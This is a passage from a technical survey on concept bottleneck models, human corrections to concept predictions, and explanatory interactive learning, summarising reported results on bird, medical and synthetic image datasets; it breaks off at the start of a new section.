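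### Later results and the trouble with the bird labels

Later studies on CUB also found a fairly small accuracy gap between bottleneck models and standard networks. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 73.8% species accuracy for a jointly trained bottleneck and 74.9% for a standard network. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, report 70% for a bottleneck and 73% for a standard network. Both standard networks scored below the 82.5% reported in 2020, but the studies used different networks and training set-ups, so accuracies can only be compared within each study. On Pascal-Part, which labels objects by their parts, Alshami and colleagues found a wider gap, with 80% for the bottleneck and 89% for the standard network.

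The majority vote makes the bird results hard to interpret. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels matched the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the mismatches come from crowdworkers' mistakes, and the rest come from hidden body parts and differences within a species, such as those between males and females. A model with 95% concept accuracy on the voted labels must therefore often be predicting what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows.

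The vote also gives each species its own combination of 112 concept values, so the concepts together identify the species. Kalampalikis and colleagues predicted the species perfectly from the voted labels. When Saralajew and colleagues used the original labels for each image, their best classifier reached only 37.5% accuracy. Noise in those labels lowers the figure, so it isn't a strict upper limit, but it is far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models usually score. Training on the original labels instead of the voted ones lowered a joint bottleneck model's species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%.

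Saralajew and colleagues also found that joint training greatly reduced concept accuracy in their network, which scored each concept from small patches of the image. Adding the task loss raised the species accuracy of a linear probe on the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Koh and colleagues' joint model had shown no such drop on the same dataset, so the effect of joint training on concept accuracy depends heavily on the rest of the design.

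### Radiologists' concepts in newer medical models

Concept bottlenecks suit medicine because doctors already describe images with an agreed vocabulary, but concept labels are expensive because only specialists can supply them. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) studied what happens when radiologists have labelled the concepts for only some of the patients. Their models classified findings as malignant or benign in three datasets of mammogram masses, mammogram calcifications, and lung nodules in CT scans. The concepts included the shape and margin of a mass and whether a nodule had spikes radiating from it.

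For patients without concept labels, Ma and Gilhuijs used a summary of medical knowledge instead: how often each concept occurs in malignant and in benign cases. One loss term compares these frequencies with the model's average predictions for each group, much like Druck and colleagues' target for messages containing "puck". The researchers also used medical knowledge to choose the starting weights of the final layer. The weight for concept *k* starts at

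*wₖ* = logit *P*(malignant | *k* present) − logit *P*(malignant | *k* absent),

where logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 80% of masses with a certain margin are malignant and 30% of those without it are, the weight starts at 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.24.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results below are averages over runs in which 0, 5, 10 or 20% of patients had concept labels.

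| Dataset | Concept AUC, standard bottleneck | Concept AUC, with medical knowledge | Diagnosis AUC, standard bottleneck | Diagnosis AUC, with medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.615 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Lung nodules | 0.547 | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.773 |

On the breast masses, the standard bottleneck model diagnosed almost as well as the improved one, but its concept predictions were not much better than guesses. With so few concept labels, training could use the units for whatever helped the diagnosis. A good diagnosis from a bottleneck model therefore doesn't show that the model learned the concepts. Most of the improvement in the mammogram concepts came from the starting weights. The frequencies in these runs came from the training patients' concept labels, so the method used more human input than the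 percentages reflect. Rougher frequencies based on general radiology knowledge gave a concept AUC of 0.681 for masses and 0.726 for calcifications. General medical image–text models, which predicted the concepts without any concept labels, scored around 0.50.

Some newer models also represent how concepts depend on each other. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) warns that dependencies learned from medical images may be spurious or clinically implausible. The list of concepts can also be incomplete. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) points out that subtle cues in an image may worry a clinician even when each listed feature looks benign. A model that can only use the listed features cannot represent those cues.

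### When the concept list is incomplete

If two classes have the same concept values, no final layer can tell them apart. Kalampalikis and colleagues show this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their eight concepts included "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a model given that concept can still only guess which of the three a picture shows. A linear classifier given the true concept values got 60% of the pictures right, compared with 92.7% for a standard network.

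Alshami and colleagues found an even larger loss on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes. A standard network scored 77%, but predicting the class from the true concept values gave only about 12% accuracy. Bottleneck models restricted to yes-or-no concept values scored 9 to 10%, although they got 98% of the concepts right.

Ordinary bottleneck models, which pass on a graded score for each concept, reached 71% on PartImageNet and 91.2% on the clothing dataset. They must have used more than the concepts' meanings to do this. For example, a score of 0.95 for "tops" might stand for a shirt and 0.85 for a pullover, although both scores mean "yes". Passing on extra information in this way is called leakage, and it can hide that the concept list is incomplete.

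The final layer can also be too simple to compute the answer, even from a complete list of concepts. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear layer can compute this, because each concept counts towards "yes" when the other is absent and against it when the other is present.

The most direct remedy is to add a channel of numbers *z* that the network computes from the input, with no concept labels attached. The final layer uses both the predicted concepts *ĉ* and *z*, so that *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, *z*). On the clothing pictures, Kalampalikis and colleagues' own model scored 57.1% without this channel and 92.4% with it. However, *f* may come to rely on *z* for everything. To discourage this, they switch off the whole channel at random during training, so the model must also learn to answer from the concepts.

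Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its channel. They compare its normal predictions with its predictions when *z* no longer depends on the input, and count how many stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on this measure, even on a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the two sets of predictions. In a linear model that classified people in photographs as young or not, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (84.75% against 84.94%) and shifted much of the weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

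### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room instead of adding a separate channel. For each concept *i*, the network computes two vectors from the image, *ĉᵢ*⁺ for "present" and *ĉᵢ*⁻ for "absent". A small layer reads both and outputs the probability *p̂ᵢ* that the concept is present. The final layer then receives the mixture

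*ĉᵢ* = *p̂ᵢ* *ĉᵢ*⁺ + (1 − *p̂ᵢ*) *ĉᵢ*⁻.

If *p̂ᵢ* is 0.8 and the two vectors are (2, −1) and (0, 1), the mixture is (1.6, −0.6). Training minimises a joint loss like the one above, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities. In the bird experiments, each vector had 16 numbers, so 112 concepts gave the final layer 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Because the vectors come from the image, the one for "hooked beak" can encode the exact shape of the beak, or something else about the bird that helps identify it.

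The researchers compared task accuracy on five datasets, and the table below gives the results for three of them. In the first, the label was whether exactly one of two concepts was true. The second was CUB. The third used photographs of celebrities, sorted into 256 classes by eight facial attributes. Only six of those attributes had concept labels, so knowing all six perfectly still leaves four possible classes.

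| Model | Exactly one of two | CUB | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concept labels | 99.3% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Bottleneck, yes-or-no values | 51.3% | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Bottleneck, probabilities | 51.4% | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Bottleneck with an unsupervised channel | 99.2% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 99.2% | 77.1% | 30.6% |

Both remedies solved the first problem, on which a plain bottleneck did little better than guessing, and both helped on the faces. The unsupervised channel looks worse on CUB, but its results varied widely between runs. With only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, the model with the channel scored 77.2% and the concept embedding model 76.8%. A plain channel can therefore be about as accurate as paired vectors. The stronger argument for paired vectors is that the model responds better when a person corrects a concept. They also held more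 information about the 84 unused bird concepts, which linear probes predicted with 94.3% accuracy from the concept embedding model and 91.8% from the model with the channel.

Newer tests suggest that concept embedding models do about as well as standard networks on CUB, without the clear lead they had in 2022. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.8% for the concept embedding model and 81.7% for the standard network, and Alshami and colleagues found 73% for both. On Pascal-Part, the concept embedding model scored lower than the standard network, with 81% against 89%.

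The concept probabilities that a user would see don't account for all of this accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information passes through concepts, since the concept labels supervise each whole vector. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe to predict the species from the probabilities alone. The probe reached 69.7%, while the model reached 76.9%. With the original image-by-image labels, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. Debot and Marra accordingly count the vectors as a kind of extra channel.

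### Concept labels as a side loss

A network can also learn concepts without passing its answer through them. In this design, a shared representation *r*(*x*) feeds two separate outputs, one for the task and one for the concepts. Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*r*(*xᵢ*)), *yᵢ*) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(*qⱼ*(*r*(*xᵢ*)), *cᵢⱼ*),

where *qⱼ* is the output for concept *j*. The formula resembles the joint bottleneck loss, but here *f* reads the whole representation instead of the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues tried this too. Its species error on CUB was 16.2%, the lowest of all their models, and its error on the X-ray grades was 0.425, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. Someone who only wants concept labels to improve accuracy may therefore not need a bottleneck.

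The drawback is that the network can represent a hooked beak and still classify the bird by the water behind it. Changing the concept output has no effect on the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on it. The designs differ mainly in how far they rule this out:

| Design | What the final layer receives | What the design guarantees about the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, yes-or-no values | One yes or no per concept | The answer depends only on which concepts the model marks as present |
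| Bottleneck, graded scores | One number per concept | The answer depends only on the concept units, but their exact values can carry other information |
| Bottleneck with an unsupervised channel | Concept values and unnamed numbers | The answer can use the concepts, but nothing sets a minimum unless training limits the channel |
| Concept embedding model | One mixed vector per concept | Each probability controls a mixture that feeds the answer, but the vectors can carry other information |
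| Side loss | The shared representation | Training pushes the representation to encode the concepts, but the answer need not use them |

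## What does a model do when a person corrects its concepts?

When a person corrects a concept, the model recomputes its answer from the new value. Take the cormorant again, in the case where the model gives webbed feet a probability of only 0.1, perhaps because grass partly hides them. The exchange runs like this:

1. The model shows its concept values, which are 0.1 for webbed feet, 0.2 for a flat bill and 0.8 for a hooked beak. As before, they give a total of −2.0 and a 12% probability of "waterbird", so the answer is "landbird".
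2. The person can make out the webbing and changes 0.1 to 1.
3. The final layer adds up the contributions again and leaves the other values alone. The total is now 4.0 + 0.4 − 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.6, so the probability of "waterbird" is 83% and the answer changes.

If the person then sets the flat bill to 0 and the hooked beak to 1, the total falls to 1.0 and the probability to 73%. Both corrections are true, but they lower the probability of the right answer because a hooked beak counts against "waterbird" and cormorants are unusual waterbirds.

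This basic kind of intervention repairs one prediction but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will probably make the same mistake on the next half-hidden foot. Koh and colleagues left open how a model could learn from corrections.

### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues used stored annotations in place of a person. On the knee X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of patients. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

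The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but best once all ten concepts were correct. It was the only one of the three whose final layers had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In a joint model with a very low weight on the concept loss (λ = 0.01), corrections slightly increased the error, because its units no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

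On the bird photographs, the researchers sorted related concepts into 28 groups and corrected each group together, so that one answer about wing colour set the values of "black wings", "red wings" and every other wing colour. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they corrected the groups in random order and many were irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

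In the sequential and joint bird models, the final layer takes each concept's raw score as input, before σ turns it into a probability. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by setting its score to a high or low value from the training data (the 95th or 5th percentile). A joint model that passed on probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed on raw scores.

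### Why an unnamed channel weakens corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts had little effect on the accuracy of hybrid models, which have an added channel of unnamed numbers. The hybrids started out accurate, but after several corrections even plain bottleneck models were more accurate.

This is because a correction changes only the named value. In the bird experiments, the hybrid's final layer received 1,792 numbers, of which only 112 were concept values. The other 1,680 also described the image, and a correction left them unchanged. Suppose the cormorant model gave webbed feet a weight of 1 instead of 4 and took the rest of its evidence from unnamed numbers. If its total were also −2.0, the same correction would raise it only to −1.1. The probability of "waterbird" would be 25%, so the model would still answer "landbird".

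In a concept embedding model, a correction replaces a whole vector. The earlier example used the vectors (2, −1) for "present" and (0, 1) for "absent". If the model predicts a probability of 0.1 that the concept is present, the final layer receives (0.2, 0.8). Once a person confirms that the concept is present, the layer receives (2, −1). These models responded strongly to corrections if training had prepared them for it.

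A model that depends more on its concepts is also harmed more by wrong concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports tests in which the models that bypassed their concepts the least gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

Nobody wants to check 112 concepts for every photograph, so several systems choose the questions. In Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, the program gives each unanswered concept *i* the score

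*sᵢ* = α*Uᵢ* + β*Eᵢ* − γ*qᵢ*.

*Uᵢ* is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, measured by its entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. *Eᵢ* is the expected effect of the concept on the model's final prediction. The program sets the concept to each possible value, averages the resulting probabilities of the currently predicted class, weighted by how likely each value is, and takes the difference from the current probability. *qᵢ* is the price of getting a person's answer about the concept. The program rescales the three measures to a common range, asks about the concept with the highest score, enters the person's answer and recalculates. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out. The researchers tuned the weights α, β and γ on held-out data.

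For the cormorant before any corrections, the first two measures disagree:

| Concept | Predicted probability | Uncertainty (bits) | "Waterbird" if absent | "Waterbird" if present | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | 0.47 | 8% | 83% | 0.039 |
| Flat bill | 0.2 | 0.72 | 8% | 40% | 0.028 |
| Hooked beak | 0.8 | 0.72 | 23% | 10% | 0.007 |

The model is most wrong about webbed feet, but that concept comes last when concepts are ranked by uncertainty alone. It comes first when they are ranked by expected effect, because the answer depends so heavily on it.

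Chauhan and colleagues tested three kinds of price:

- **Unit costs:** every answer costs the same, which suits bird features that anyone can recognise.
- **Random costs:** each concept gets a random price from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the results over ten sets of prices for the birds and the knee X-rays.
- **Expert-set costs:** for CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, domain experts helped to set prices of 1, 3 or 10. Almost anyone can spot a pacemaker or other support device, while some of the other findings need a radiologist.

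When every question cost the same, the program beat a fixed order of questions on all three datasets. The paper's abstract reports a gain from five questions of 5–10% over competitive methods, while its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. When costs differed, the full score gave better accuracy for the same total cost than a version that ignored cost. On the bird dataset, choosing questions by uncertainty or by expected effect beat the fixed order, and combining the two did better still. An idealised program that was given the right answer and used it to pick questions did noticeably better than all of these, so there is room for better selection rules.

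In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared six rules for choosing which concepts to correct. To halve the species error on the birds, a program had to correct 43 concepts when it chose them at random, but 12 when it chose the most uncertain ones. When each question covered a whole group of concepts, the difference shrank to 11 groups against 7. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from experts, the best rule favoured concepts whose answers were expected to change the prediction most, but its lead over random choice was smaller.

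That rule's score is

*sᵢ* = (1 − *ĉᵢ*) *D*(*ŷ*₀ ‖ *ŷ*) + *ĉᵢ* *D*(*ŷ*₁ ‖ *ŷ*),

where *ŷ* is the current set of class probabilities, *ŷ*₀ and *ŷ*₁ are the probabilities with concept *i* set to 0 or 1, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike Chauhan and colleagues' *Eᵢ*, it measures the size of each possible change before averaging, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. It has to run the final layer 2*k* + 2 times for *k* concepts, or 226 times for the birds, but this usually costs far less than an expert's time.

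Shin and colleagues also set a total number of corrections for each batch of images, so that difficult images could receive more than easy ones. This worked better than giving every image the same number.

### Preparing a model for corrections during training

Ordinary training never shows a model a corrected concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained their 2022 concept embedding models with corrections, replacing each predicted concept probability with the true label a quarter of the time. When a probability was replaced, the task loss updated only the vector for the concept's true state, "present" or "absent". This made later corrections more effective. Hybrids trained with the same replacements still responded less well to corrections than the embedding models did, and the replacements seemed to hurt plain bottlenecks whose concept lists were incomplete.

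Random replacement treats every concept as equally worth correcting, and an error after many corrections costs the model no more than an error after none. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, changed both. They added a small network that chooses which concept to ask about, and trained it together with the rest of the model. For each training example:

1. The program fills in the true value of each concept with probability 0.25, and the model makes a first prediction *ŷ*₀.
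2. The program draws a number of further corrections, *n*, between 1 and a limit that varies from 2 to 6 over the course of training.
3. The small network picks *n* concepts one at a time, and the program fills in their true values from the stored labels.
4. The model makes a second prediction, *ŷₙ*.

The task loss combines both predictions:

task loss = [ℓ(*ŷ*₀, *y*) + γⁿ ℓ(*ŷₙ*, *y*)] / (1 + γⁿ).

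Here γ is 1.1 and has nothing to do with the price weight above. After six corrections, γⁿ is 1.77, so a mistake in the second prediction counts 1.77 times as much as one in the first. The full objective is

task loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × question loss.

The question loss trains the small network to choose the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the right class. The program can compute which concept this is during training because it has both the concept labels and the class labels. This requires no extra annotation because the simulated corrections reuse the concept labels the model already trains on. The corrections also change the weights, including those that produce the concept vectors.

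Before any corrections, the results were mixed. After about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, were corrected, the new models gained about 10% in accuracy on the bird and celebrity-face datasets and did better than all the older models. The table uses the best-performing λ₂ for each dataset and averages concept AUC over the concepts.

| Model | Species accuracy, birds | Concept AUC, birds | Class accuracy, faces | Concept AUC, faces |
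|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 79.0% | 0.945 | 31.0% | 0.853 |
| Trained with chosen corrections | 78.0% | 0.925 | 38.1% | 0.883 |

On the birds, training for corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in these models than in ordinary bottleneck and concept embedding models. The final layer can still use the extra information in a concept's vector after a correction, so training for corrections may encourage leakage. The researchers suggest that the leakage may be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations. But because of it, a large gain from correcting "hooked beak" doesn't show that the vector represents only the beak.

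### Reusing a correction

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, kept the corrections that earlier systems threw away. When a person corrects an image, their program stores the correction together with the image's encoding, the list of numbers that feeds the concept units. For a new image with encoding *e*, it finds the nearest stored encoding *e*′ and applies this rule:

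if ‖*e* − *e*′‖ ≤ *t*, apply the stored correction; otherwise, leave the prediction alone.

The threshold *t* sets how similar two images must be for a correction to one to be reused on the other. The researchers looked for the largest value at which reusing corrections didn't reduce overall accuracy. The memory of past corrections can also flag images that resemble several past mistakes, so that a person can check them.

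The researchers simulated the corrections on one set of images and tested reusing them on another. The bird test used altered versions of the photographs. In the digit tasks, the models classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. One digit model had seen very few nines in training, and the other had learned from digits with misleading colours. For comparison, they also trained the original models further.

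| Task accuracy | Original model | With stored corrections | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, few nines in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory was good at detecting mistakes. On the bird images where it applied stored corrections, the original model had been right only 5.0% of the time, and the corrections raised this to 88.7%. But the birds are a favourable case, because the majority vote makes a correction stored for one crow right for any other crow.

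Steinmann and colleagues' method doesn't change the network's weights, so the representation stays the same. This makes corrections quick to apply and easy to undo. The method worked best when the model had seen too few examples of one digit. Further training worked much better on the misleading colours, probably because that error affected many images and changing the weights could reduce the model's reliance on colour itself.

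### Stored answers in place of people

All of these experiments took their corrections from stored annotations. The knee X-rays are closest to real use, since most of the values came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues think that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would require careful studies with people.

The bird results are harder to apply to real users. In Shin and colleagues' tests, correcting every concept reduced the species error to 0%, but the voted labels alone identify the species, so a full set of corrections reveals the answer. On the skin images, the error was still about 29% after every concept was set to its true value. The vote can also make a truthful correction harmful. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and correctly marking those as white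 can lead the model to the wrong species.

Hidden body parts cause another problem. Many experiments set a concept to "absent" if the relevant part isn't visible, so a black tern with hidden wings is labeled as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to images on which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The model's error in predicting species rose with each intervention, to more than seven times its original level.

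Question-selection rules make this situation more likely, because the model is often uncertain about the parts that are hard to see. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the program asks about the colour under a bird's tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which are folded. The stored labels include answers to both questions, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to answer them.

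Some tests of "human intervention" involve no people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions as the bottleneck. One model describes the image, and a second classifies the description without seeing the image. In the intervention test, a program used the correct label to choose the most important phrase for that class, then added it to the description. Accuracy on the 20 bird species that the system most often got wrong rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. A real user would not have the label and would have to find a useful correction by looking at the bird.

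## What happens when a person corrects a model's explanation?

A person can also object to what a model relied on to make a prediction. A birdwatcher who thinks "right answer, but it relied on the water" can't express this with a task label or a concept intervention, because the label and the concept values may all be correct. A program that accepts such objections has to show the person what the model relied on, then use the objection to change the model's weights. Researchers call this explanatory interactive learning.

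The explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the answer. For a photograph, it looks like a heat map over the picture. The simplest version uses input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation at the network's last convolutional layer, which still preserves the positions of things in the image, and produces a coarser map. LIME, which works with any kind of model, repeatedly changes or hides parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the original model's answers.

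### Penalising reliance on the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the correction into the training loss. A person marks the irrelevant parts of an input with a mask *A*, where *Aₙⱼ* = 1 if input feature *j* is irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

*L* = − Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *Aₙⱼ* ∂/∂*xₙⱼ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ* )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²,

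where *k* runs over the classes and θᵢ are the model's weights. The first term is the usual task loss, and the last one keeps the weights small. The middle term penalises the model if a small change in a marked pixel would change its log probabilities. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term, so people don't have to annotate every image.

Suppose an image has four pixels, two showing a waterbird and two showing water, and each has the value 1. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and applies σ to get *p*, the probability of "waterbird". The table compares two possible sets of weights:

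| Pixel | Marked irrelevant | Weight, water model | Penalty, water model | Weight, bird model | Penalty, bird model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, left | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bird, right | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Water, left | Yes | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.2 | 0.023 |
| Water, right | Yes | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.2 | 0.023 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 0.742 | 2.0 | 0.046 |

Both models give "waterbird" a probability of 88%, so their task loss is the same, 0.127. The sum of their squared weights is also the same, so their losses differ only in the middle term. With two classes, the gradient for pixel *j* is (1 − 2*p*)*wⱼ*, or −0.76*wⱼ* here, and the penalty is its square. With λ₁ = 0.2, the mask adds 0.148 to the water model's loss and 0.009 to the bird model's, so training favours the bird model.

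Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. Researchers usually choose settings like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but that is misleading if the held-out images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equally large.

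They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network scored 55% on the test. When the penalty was applied using masks that marked the squares as irrelevant, the network scored 96%, the same as that kind of network scored on ordinary digits.

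In another test, two rules explained the labels equally well because, in each small image, either the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differed, or neither was true. The network always learned the corner rule. It took about 1,000 masks over the corners, or 5% of the dataset, to make it switch to the other rule. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

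The method can also work without masks. Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalizing each for relying on the pixels that earlier models had used most, so that an expert could compare the explanations and pick the most sensible model. On the digits, a single step restored the 96% accuracy, although some later models went back to using the squares.

### Turning a correction into new examples

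Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, used corrections to change the data instead of the loss. Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations to active learning:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME shows which parts of the example influenced the prediction.
3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
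4. For each marked part, the program makes *c* copies of the example and changes that part in each copy. It can fill in random values, an alternative value or the same part of another example from that class. The label stays the same.
5. The program adds the example and its copies to the training set and retrains the model.

In the four-pixel image, one such copy might set both water pixels to 0 and keep the label "waterbird". The water model's total falls from 2.0 to 0.4, so it gives the right answer a probability of 60%, with a task loss of 0.51. The bird model's total falls to 1.6, which gives 83% and a loss of 0.18. The bird model now has the lower task loss without any extra term.

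Teso and Kersting tested these copies on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading grey square. A simple neural network scored 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training image, and 85% with three copies, the same as with the gradient penalty. The program altered every training image at once without waiting for a person to find the problem, so this experiment tested only the copies.

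On the colour images with two equally good rules, the copies had little effect on a support vector machine that spreads its weight over many features, because it could fit the new examples while still using both rules. A version that favours a few large weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the simulated user preferred.

Changing the data works with any model, including those without gradients, but it is hard to decide what should replace the marked part. Random values are fine for a grey square, but a duck surrounded by random pixels looks unlike any image the model will receive in use. The training set also grows quickly, since marking four parts of an image with *c* = 5 adds 20 copies. The gradient penalty needs no replacement content, but it requires a model with gradients and a suitable λ₁. It also limits only the effect of small changes to the marked pixels, whereas changing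 the data can replace a whole lake.

### When the background really does predict the answer

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the gradient penalty to plant disease. Their networks had to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves the researchers had infected with a fungus. The researchers cut discs from the leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel called agar, and took colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths.

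The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network identified infected leaves by the agar around them, even when the spots were easy to see. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently.

A plant biologist examined the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. This one judgement was enough to define a mask for every image. The researchers then retrained the networks with a penalty on gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Since they had no images without the shortcut, they made some by replacing the background in the test images with a constant value.

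| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour photographs, original background | 89% | 87% |

The correction could work and still lower accuracy from 99% to 95%, because the background, like the surgeons' ink marks on skin lesions, did help to predict the label. On the third set of images, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one classified 82% correctly.

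The correction worked less well on the colour photographs, where none of the settings the researchers tried made the network fully ignore the agar. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary photographs don't record, so the colour network may have had too little information about the leaf to replace the shortcut that the correction discouraged.

### Correcting a property instead of a place

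An attribution map shows which part of an image a model relied on, but often not which feature of that part. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrate this with training images in which each digit had its own colour. A network learned to rely on colour, and its accuracy fell from 100% in training to 23% on digits with other colours. Its attribution map still highlighted the digit, as a person would want. A mask can't fix this because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

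Stammer and colleagues therefore built a model in two parts. The first turns a picture into a table that lists every object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class from this table. Attribution scores for the table's entries can then show that the model relied on a cube's grey colour, not just that it relied on the cube. The person corrects the explanation by marking entries in the table.

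They tested the model on computer-generated scenes. Scenes in the first class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always grey in the training images. The second class had a similarly misleading property, a metal sphere, and the third had none. A harder version had seven classes, four of them with misleading properties. In the test images, these properties no longer predicted the class.

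| Model and type of correction | Three classes, before | Three classes, after | Seven classes, before | Seven classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, masks over pixels | 70.3% | 70.8% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| Two-part model, corrections to concepts | 81.7% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

The concept corrections in this table are very generous because the simulated user gave the complete rule for each class, which comes close to giving the model the answer. The first part of the model had also learned from labels for every object's properties. A more realistic correction was the single rule "grey is never relevant", applied to all images at once. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, and results varied widely between runs.

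People can also correct concepts that a program finds by itself. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes an interface for this:

1. A program takes 50 to 100 images of a class, cuts them into patches and groups similar patches into visual concepts. It ranks these by their importance to the network.
2. The person sees a graph of the four most important concepts and their spatial relationships. For school buses, one of the four was a patch of foliage.
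3. The person can replace any of the four with one of 21 other concepts and can remove or change the relationships. Checking and editing a graph takes about a minute.
4. A second network, which takes such graphs as input, learns to classify images using the edited concepts and relationships.
5. The original network retrains to match the second network's probabilities for the edited classes. For the other classes, it retrains to match its own earlier probabilities. The true labels also guide the retraining.

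Each edit applies to a whole class, so nobody has to check individual images. The researchers tried the interface on six datasets, including images of cats, cars and buildings, and had people edit the two or three classes that the network confused most. Accuracy on those classes rose by 3.3 to 10 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

Edits by machine-learning experts raised accuracy on vehicles from ImageNet from 68.8% to 72.3%. Edits by 22 people without that background raised it to 71.1%, so the interface doesn't seem to require much technical knowledge. But these figures compare the edited network with the original one, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on difficult classes.

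### Showing the model where to look

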